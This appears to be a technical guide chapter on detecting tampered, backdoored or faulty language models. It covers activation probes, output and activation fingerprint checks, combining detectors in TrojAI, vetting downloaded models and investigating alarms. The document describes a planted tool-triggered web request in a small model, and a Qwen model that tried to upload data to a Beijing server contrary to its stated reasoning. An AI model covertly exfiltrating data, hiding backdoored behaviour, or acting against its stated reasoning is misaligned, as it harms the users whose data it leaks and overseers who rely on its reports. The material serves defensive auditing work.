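| Check | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with direct harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Probe's gap between unsafe and safe answers | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
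| Complied after the most effective push found | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Complied after a random push of the same size | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| LVS | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
| Steps of harmful training until 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

The contrast is large, and the random pushes show that it isn't just general sensitivity to disturbance. But the static audits were weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. The altered Llama complied with five of the battery's only 15 disguised harmful requests, and the original complied with none. A paired test on five such differences gives $p = 2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.0625$, so even this result is not significant at the 5% level. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, partly because the altered Gemma did slightly better than its original. That's reasonable, but a later test on Llama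 suggests the difference is real. They searched for text that would make each version comply when added to a harmful request, and succeeded on 52% of requests with the altered version and 16% with the original. This search needs the weights, but it produces an ordinary prompt. A larger behavioural battery might well have flagged the altered Llama.

The static internal check was also narrow. The probe had learned to distinguish refusals from compliant answers, and the altered model's refusals were real refusals. Jiang and colleagues found a large difference elsewhere, without intervening on the models. At the last token of a harmful prompt, the altered models' middle-layer activations had moved almost all the way from the original's position to that of an openly harmful model, measured along the line between the two. The researchers point out that an auditor would not have the harmful model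 that defines this line. But an auditor with the original model could compare its activations directly with the altered model's, as Google's scanner AMS does at the same token, and might have detected the change.

LVS also requires the original model for comparison. The altered Qwen scored 0.22, the same as the untouched Gemma and slightly less than the untouched Llama, so no single threshold separates altered from original models. Even comparing Qwen with its own original was inconclusive when the researchers paired the scores by prompt. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because it has no harmlessness left to lose. A tester using LVS alone would therefore pass it, but a plain refusal test would catch it.

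The interventions used more information than the static audits. The main search was given the layer to target and the size of the push, but not its direction. LVS was higher in the altered models across a range of middle layers, so an auditor who tried several layers would probably still have noticed a difference.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from five public models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four had normal safety training, but one of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, still raised an alarm because it complied with 16 of 60 requests under a targeted push and only 8 under a random one ($p = 0.008$). Like the alarm that AMS raised on Mistral's official release, this one is presumably false as a sign of tampering, but it may be a correct warning about how easily someone could undo the model's safety training. The fifth model had lost its safety training and complied with 73% of direct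 requests, so no internal check was needed to detect the loss.

### Accidental faults

Planted behaviour is a poor guide to serving faults, which usually affect answers on every subject and have no trigger. *DiFR* compares an output check with an activation check on such faults, using the same three models and the same prompts for both. Both checks compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. These conditions are more equal than in the other studies, although neither check is a full behavioural battery.

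The output check, Token-DiFR, takes advantage of how many servers choose tokens. The server adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to each token's score $z_i$ and picks the highest total. If the tester knows the seed that produced the random numbers, the trusted copy should nearly always pick the same token. When the service returns token $a$ and the trusted copy picks $b$, the discrepancy is

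$$\delta = (z_b + T g_b) - (z_a + T g_a)$$

It is 0 if the tokens match. In Activation-DiFR, the service instead compresses its activations into a fingerprint of a few numbers per token, which the tester compares with the trusted copy's fingerprint. The table gives the approximate number of tokens each check needed for reliable detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Fault | Output check | Activation check |
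|---|---|---|
| Weights stored at 4 bits | 100–500 | 1–4 |
| Attention data stored at 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |
| Wrong temperature (1.1 instead of 1.0) | A few thousand | Can't detect |

The activation check needs few tokens because lower precision changes the activations at every token, while more than 95% of the tokens themselves may stay the same. But it can't detect errors in how the tokens are then chosen, such as a wrong temperature or Anthropic's compiler bug of 2025. *DiFR* simulated a similar bug by choosing 1% of tokens at random from the top candidates, and the output check detected it on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard output check missed the mildest form of the simulated bug, but a version that gave more weight to rare large discrepancies detected it.

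The ranking could reverse depending on what the tester can access. The activation check relies on the provider sending fingerprints, and the output check relies on the tester knowing the seed. Without the seed, a tester can use the average probability that the trusted copy gives to the returned tokens, but this takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect faults such as quantisation. For open models, the tester can also set the temperature to zero so that the seed doesn't matter.

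The researchers also gave both checks a generous advantage by training each detector on examples of the fault it would later be used to detect. As in the tests for substituted models, the false-alarm rate depends on which services count as honest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a widely used Hugging Face program for running models differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit fault did. The researchers left this program out of their main set of honest configurations for that model. Counting it as honest would make the 8-bit fault harder to detect from the output alone.

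## Combining checks and investigating an alarm

Internal and behavioural checks miss different faults, so a careful tester will use both. If both raise an alarm, how much more convincing that is than a single alarm depends on how often the two checks raise false alarms on the same model.

### What agreement can show

Psychologists have also faced this problem. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) that a psychological test needs two kinds of support. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent evidence), and measurements of different traits should not agree closely, even when they use the same method (discriminant evidence). For example, if people's scores on an anxiety questionnaire closely match their scores on a sociability questionnaire, both may mainly measure people's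 habits in answering questionnaires rather than either trait.

A tester can apply the same idea to faults in a model. Suppose the tester damages many copies of one model, removing safety training from some and precision from others, and scores every copy for both faults with an internal and a behavioural check. These invented correlations would be a good result:

| | Behavioural score for lost refusals | Behavioural score for lost precision |
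|---|---|---|
| Internal score for lost refusals | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Internal score for lost precision | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The two methods agree on each fault, and both distinguish one fault from the other. The tester should also correlate the two internal scores. If that correlation were 0.80, higher than any in the table, both scores would probably be tracking something they share, such as whether the weights have changed at all.

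Published detectors rarely come with such a table. Messenger's activation score and compliance test correlated at −0.55 across 14 models, which is moderate convergent evidence. But compliance was the only behaviour measured, so we can't tell from this correlation whether the score responds specifically to lost safety training.

### Updating on a second alarm

The effect of an alarm is easiest to follow in odds:

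$$\frac{P(\text{compromised}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{compromised})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{compromised})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{clean})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For the earlier scanner, with 88% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, it is 88, which is why one alarm raised the probability from 0.1% to about 8%. A second alarm multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio must be measured on models that already set off the first check. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, the ratio is again 88 and the probability rises to about 89%. If the second check still has 88% sensitivity but fires on half the clean models that set off the first, the ratio is only 0.88/0.5 = 1.76.

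For the same batch of 10,000 models, 10 of them compromised, this comes to:

| | Compromised models | Clean models | Share of flagged models that are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check raises an alarm | 8.8 | 99.9 | 8% |
| Both do, with independent errors | 7.7 | 1.0 | 89% |
| Both do, with half the false alarms shared | 7.7 | 50 | 13% |

In the last row the second check cost as much to run as in the row above and added almost nothing.

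If the second check raises no alarm and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability falls from 8% to about 1%, which is still ten times the starting figure. If the two checks share half their false alarms, it falls only to about 2%.

Two checks tend to raise false alarms together if they read the same activations, use the same prompts or take their thresholds from the same clean models. Pairing an internal check with a behavioural one avoids the shared activations, but both can still raise a false alarm at once. For instance, a harmless fine-tune on medical records might change a model's activations and writing style enough to set off both.

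To find out whether two checks raise false alarms independently, the tester has to run both on the same large set of clean models. Among 1,000 clean models, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10. Even if the second check flags none of those 10, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate for such models is 26%. If the tester uses that bound instead of 1%, the probability of a real problem after two alarms is only about 23%. Comparing the two scores at a looser threshold requires fewer models. If each check flags 20 of 100 clean models, independent checks should both flag about 4, and an overlap of 12 would suggest that their false alarms are correlated.

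### What TrojAI gained by combining detectors

The TrojAI programme had many detectors and thousands of models with known answers, so its test team could try this on a large scale. Reese and colleagues describe two sets of experiments. In both, the test team trained a program, the combiner, to turn the probabilities that research teams' detectors had already assigned to each model into one verdict. The team trained the combiner on the test set and then scored it on the holdout set.

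The first set covered nine rounds, with 5 to 20 detectors in each. One combiner was LASSO, a weighted sum whose training pushes the weights of unhelpful detectors to zero. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), a more flexible method, applied to the detectors' outputs after they were compressed to a few numbers. The table gives each combiner's cross-entropy loss on the holdout models, where lower is better. It also gives the loss of the single detector that a buyer would have chosen from the test results.

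| Round and task | Best single detector on the test set | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.281 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2, images | 0.389 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, images | at least 0.310 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4, images | 0.323 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment of reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6, sentiment of reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, names in a text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
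| 8, questions about a passage | 0.436 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9, three language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

Both combiners won in five rounds and lost in four. The discussion in the TrojAI report counts round 6 as a win, but the report's own figures show otherwise. Some of the gains and some of the failures were large. In rounds 2 and 8, one of the combiners did worse than a constant guess of 50%, which has a loss of 0.69.

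Reese and colleagues attribute the failures to over-fitting. They note that the combiners' losses changed by 51% and 60% on average between the test and holdout sets, compared with 14% for the best individual detectors. This comparison is a little unfair because the combiners had learned from the test set, so their scores there were bound to look too good. In round 5, the SVM's loss roughly doubled from 0.087 to 0.179, but the SVM still beat every individual detector.

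Their other explanation is that the detectors made the same errors. They had hoped for an effect like the one in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added. Eleven independent detectors with 80% accuracy would give the right majority verdict 98.8% of the time, while eleven copies of one detector would still be right 80% of the time. TrojAI's detectors were between these two cases, because the team counted every submission as a separate detector and research teams often resubmitted slightly altered versions. In every round, the most similar pair of detectors had a correlation above 0.95.

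The average correlation between detectors, 0.68 to 0.87 depending on the round, is weaker evidence of shared errors than it looks, because accurate detectors correlate even when their errors are unrelated. If half of the models are backdoored and two detectors each classify 90% of all models correctly, with unrelated mistakes, their verdicts will have a correlation of 0.64. To measure shared errors, a tester should compute the correlation separately among the clean models and among the backdoored ones.

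The second set of experiments gives better evidence that using varied detectors helps. For rounds 3 and 6, the test team used random forests, which average the predictions of many small decision trees. The team grouped detectors that ranked models similarly, took the best from each group, and dropped any whose scores it could shuffle without reducing accuracy.

| Detectors in the forest | Round 3 | Round 6 |
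|---|---|---|
| All eligible | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7 detectors) |
| Selected across teams | 0.149 (5) | 0.218 (4) |
| Team A only | 0.295 (5) | – |
| Team B only | 0.233 (9) | 0.280 (4) |
| Team C only | 0.380 (3) | 0.329 (3) |

In round 6, four detectors from two teams did better than four from one team, so the gain can't come from the number of detectors. In round 3, five well-chosen detectors did as well as all 17. Both earlier combiners had lost to a single detector in round 6, so the choice of combiner also mattered. The team did not report results for forests in rounds 8 and 9, where the other combiners did badly.

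Few testers could copy this method, because the combiners were trained on hundreds of models whose true state was known (288 in round 3 and 480 in round 6). A tester with a dozen such models would do better to pick two or three checks that work in different ways and decide in advance on a simple rule for combining them.

### Which check can reveal which fault

In the table below, "change" means a check can show that something differs from the reference, but not what differs. The hash and the weight difference apply only to the file the tester has, which may not be the one a service is running.

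| Fault | Hash or signature | Weight difference | Activation check | Output comparison | Behavioural battery | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Access needed* | File and official hash | Suspect's and original's weights | Weights, or fingerprints from the provider | Text, plus a trusted copy or saved answers | Text | Usually weights |
| Bug in serving software | No | No | Only if it alters activations | Yes, with enough requests | If the damage is large | No |
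| Lower precision | Change | Change | Yes, with fingerprints | Yes | If severe | No |
| Substituted model | Change | Change | Yes, with fingerprints | Usually | If it is weaker | No |
| Safety training removed | Change | Change | Often | With harmful prompts | Yes | No |
| Backdoor | Change | Sometimes reveals the trigger | Sometimes | Only if the trigger is present | Only if the trigger is present | Sometimes |
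| New instructions or default settings | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No column covers every fault. An API customer usually has only the output comparison and the battery, which suit the first four faults and the last but will probably miss a backdoor. Someone with access to the weights has a better chance of finding a backdoor, but still needs behavioural tests for faults that arise while the model is running.

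### Vetting a downloaded model

Suppose a company wants to use a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B from an unfamiliar account on Hugging Face. The model will answer customers' questions and look up their orders. The official Llama is available as a reference. The checks that take the least time and computing should run first, because their results can make later checks unnecessary or show what those checks should look for.

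The company should scan the file for malware before loading it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor in the weights from ordinary malicious code that an attacker hides in a model file to run as soon as someone loads the model. Standard security tools are the first defence against malicious code, but a malware scan won't find a backdoor in the weights because it contains no such code.

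1. **Hash and signature.** Meta's official hash is no help with a fine-tuned model, so the company checks the uploader's signature, if there is one. If the account had claimed to offer an unmodified copy, a mismatch with Meta's hash would settle the question, and the company should download the official file instead.
2. **Weight difference.** The company subtracts the official weights and checks whether the changes fit the training that the uploader describes. Fine-tuning on customer-service conversations would normally alter many layers. Changes in only two matrices would not fit that description, and they would be worth following up even if they were tiny. If the company can afford to train several clean fine-tunes, it can also look for tokens that the changes affect unusually strongly.
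3. **Activation score.** This takes under a minute, and the company should compute it for the official model too, on prompts that did not determine the direction. A much lower score for harmful content suggests that the fine-tuning weakened the safety training, perhaps by accident.
4. **Behavioural battery.** The company runs the same battery on both models, with its real instructions and with the real tools or close imitations of them.
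5. **Trigger search.** This comes last because it takes longest and works best with clues. Tokens from the weight difference and odd subjects from the battery go to the top of the list of candidates.

Five checks raise more false alarms than one, so the company should decide beforehand which results lead to rejection and which lead only to further tests.

An Italian experiment shows why the fourth step needs the real tools. CERT-AGID, which handles computer security for Italy's public administration, trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B to make an unrequested web request whenever a particular tool server was connected. Key4biz's *AI, i modelli open-weight cinesi possono diventare cavalli di Troia?* reports that the model made the request in all six tests with that server present, and never when the server was missing or had another name. No number of test questions would have revealed the behaviour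 if the model had been run without tools. The article also describes how an attacker could publish the model first and the tool later. Passing the test therefore covers only the tools that were connected at the time, and the company should repeat the tool-use tests whenever it connects a new one.

Passing all five steps still doesn't prove that the model is clean, so the company should limit the damage a hidden fault could do. When a model tries to delete a record, it only writes a request. As Tanveer points out, the surrounding software determines whether anything happens, and it can check the request against the user's permissions and refuse it. A customer-service model that can read only one customer's orders is much less dangerous than one with free access to the database and the internet.

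### Watching a model behind an API

If the company instead buys access to a closed model, it has no model file and no trusted copy, so its best reference is the service's own past behaviour. On the first day, the company should therefore record the exact model name, its own instructions and every setting, run the full battery at least twice to see how much the results vary, and save all the answers. Comparing those scores with the maker's published results offers some protection against a service that was already degraded or compromised at the start.

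After that, a small test can run every day and a broad test battery less often, perhaps every week. The daily test might request a few dozen one-word replies to prompts for which the model's leading answers are almost equally likely, with a threshold that gives about one false alarm a year. The battery could spread its questions over different hours and mix them with ordinary traffic, because a fault may affect only some servers. It should also include some long sessions with pauses.

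The company also needs a control for its own testing software. It can send the same questions through the same scripts to a small open model whose file and settings never change. If the control's scores fall on the same day as the service's, somebody has probably altered the scoring program.

When the daily test raises an alarm, the company runs the battery at once. If the daily test raises one alarm a year by chance and the battery has a 5% false-alarm rate, the battery would falsely confirm an alarm about once in 20 years, assuming the two tests' errors are independent. Many daily alarms may instead come from harmless software updates, and the battery can show whether a change did any damage.

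Neither test is likely to find a backdoor. But the company can log every action the model requests through its tools and look for requests unrelated to the task. Such a log revealed the most widely discussed suspicious case of autumn 2026.

### The Qwen upload

On 26 October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced that Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send data to a server in Beijing during a security test. The Standard's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, a Reuters report, gives Cohere's account. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to Alibaba's cloud storage, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. The test environment had no internet connection and blocked the attempt.

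Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. It also competes with Alibaba for customers who want to run models on their own servers, which is a reason to separate its observations from its suggestions. Check Point, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, investigated further. Its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published three days after the announcement, describes 64 replays of the moment of the upload.

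An investigator should first find out how often the event recurs. Cohere put the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 actions across its tests. At that rate, 64 fresh actions would have had less than a 0.07% chance of producing an upload, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000 actions. Replaying the critical moment avoids this problem, because everything that led up to the upload is already in the model's input. The investigator can use 64 replays to estimate how likely an upload was in that situation, to within about 12 percentage points, but not how often such situations arise. Even if none of the 64 replays had produced an upload, the true rate at that moment could have been as high as 4.6%.

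Cohere also calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week might have up to 100 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends on the service's tasks resembling Cohere's tests. A coding agent may have opportunities to upload a file all day, while a bank's customer-service model may hardly ever have one.

The investigator then checks for **ordinary causes outside the model**, such as a changed instruction, a different software version or an Alibaba address on the test machine. They change one at a time and replay the incident to see which ones matter. Cohere maintained that the original upload happened without prompting. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Cohere later published the raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour, so other people can check the claim instead of relying on Cohere's assurance.

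To test whether a backdoor or a bad habit from training caused the behaviour, investigators need specific hypotheses that predict different things. A habit is plausible because companies train such models in thousands of practice environments. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports outside researchers' argument that the model would learn to save files to Alibaba's cloud by default if those environments routinely stored files there.

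| Test | Expected with a typical backdoor | Expected with a training habit |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the uploads go? | The same place each time | Various places common in the training data |
| What do they contain? | Data of use to the attacker | Placeholders and test strings |
| What if one detail of the prompt changes? | Uploads stop once the trigger is gone | Uploads become somewhat more or less frequent |
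| Will the model complete a half-written network command with an Alibaba address? | Quite possibly | Quite possibly |

When Cohere ran the test in the last row, the model sometimes completed the half-written command with addresses of Alibaba's servers. Critics objected that the test steered the model towards this behaviour. The larger problem is that both hypotheses predict the result, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it hardly helps to choose between them. Giving the same command to models from other companies would be more informative, because it would show whether they fill in their own makers' addresses.

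Two observations favour the habit explanation, though neither rules out a backdoor. The file contained only a test string, and Wes (2026) writes in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the destinations varied in Check Point's follow-up. Evidence for a backdoor would have to look more like CERT-AGID's, where the request appeared every time with one condition and never without it. Even if CERT-AGID had run only six tests without its server, a split that clean would occur by chance one time in 924. By mid-November, nobody had reported such a condition for the Qwen upload.

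**Decide.** The investigator may never establish the cause, but the company still has to choose what to do. If a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$, it is worth taking when the probability of a real fault exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{L}$$

If switching models costs $20,000 and running a compromised one would cost $1 million, the company should switch whenever the probability of compromise is above 2%. The single alarm in the earlier example, with a probability of 8%, would be enough. Accusing the supplier of sabotage requires a far higher probability, because even at the 89% reached after two independent alarms, the accusation would be wrong about one time in nine.

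The most useful precaution for the Qwen model is to block network connections that the task doesn't need, which stops the upload whether it comes from a backdoor or a habit. Cohere's test environment did this, and it takes very little effort. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, advised companies to treat open models like any other program downloaded from the internet, which seems right whatever the cause.

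### When the checks disagree

An internal alarm on a model that behaves normally can mean that the model has a hidden fault, or that it had unusual but harmless training. Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2 had a hidden fault but looked normal on ordinary prompts. Comparing its weights with the original model's revealed a large outlier, and a separate check of the singular values flagged one of the two altered matrices. Harmless fine-tuning can also produce an outlier, so an outlier alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

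The tester should use the internal result to choose new behavioural tests. If the weights point to a token, the tester should put it in a range of prompts. If the activations point to a subject, the next battery should cover it. The tester should also measure clean models that had the same kind of training, to see whether the suspect model's score is unusual among them. If the alarm concerns safety, the model may also refuse harmful requests now but comply after a small change to its activations. Jiang and colleagues describe this audit gap, which matters a good deal to someone who plans to fine-tune the model further.

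If none of these tests finds anything, the company should switch to an official version if one would do the same job. Trying to repair the suspect model is a poor option. The planted output in Phi-2 survived light pruning, which sets a small share of the weights to zero, and Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem.

The opposite disagreement, bad behaviour with normal internal scores, is easier to handle. A failure that the tester can reproduce counts whatever the activations look like. The abliterated Gemma passed Google's scanner but complied with every harmful request in Messenger's test, so it was unsafe to deploy. The normal score is useful mainly for locating the fault, because it makes some causes less likely.

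To find the cause, the tester swaps one component at a time and asks the same questions again. A tester who has the weights can run them on another machine with different serving software. If the answers return to normal, the weights are probably fine and the fault is in the original software or hardware. If the answers stay bad, the tester puts the official weights on the original machine, and then removes the company's own instructions. An API customer can't swap the weights but can send the question without any instructions, or reach the same model through another cloud provider. Comparing providers would have helped during Anthropic's routing bug in August 2025, because the bug hardly affected customers who used the same models through Amazon or Google.
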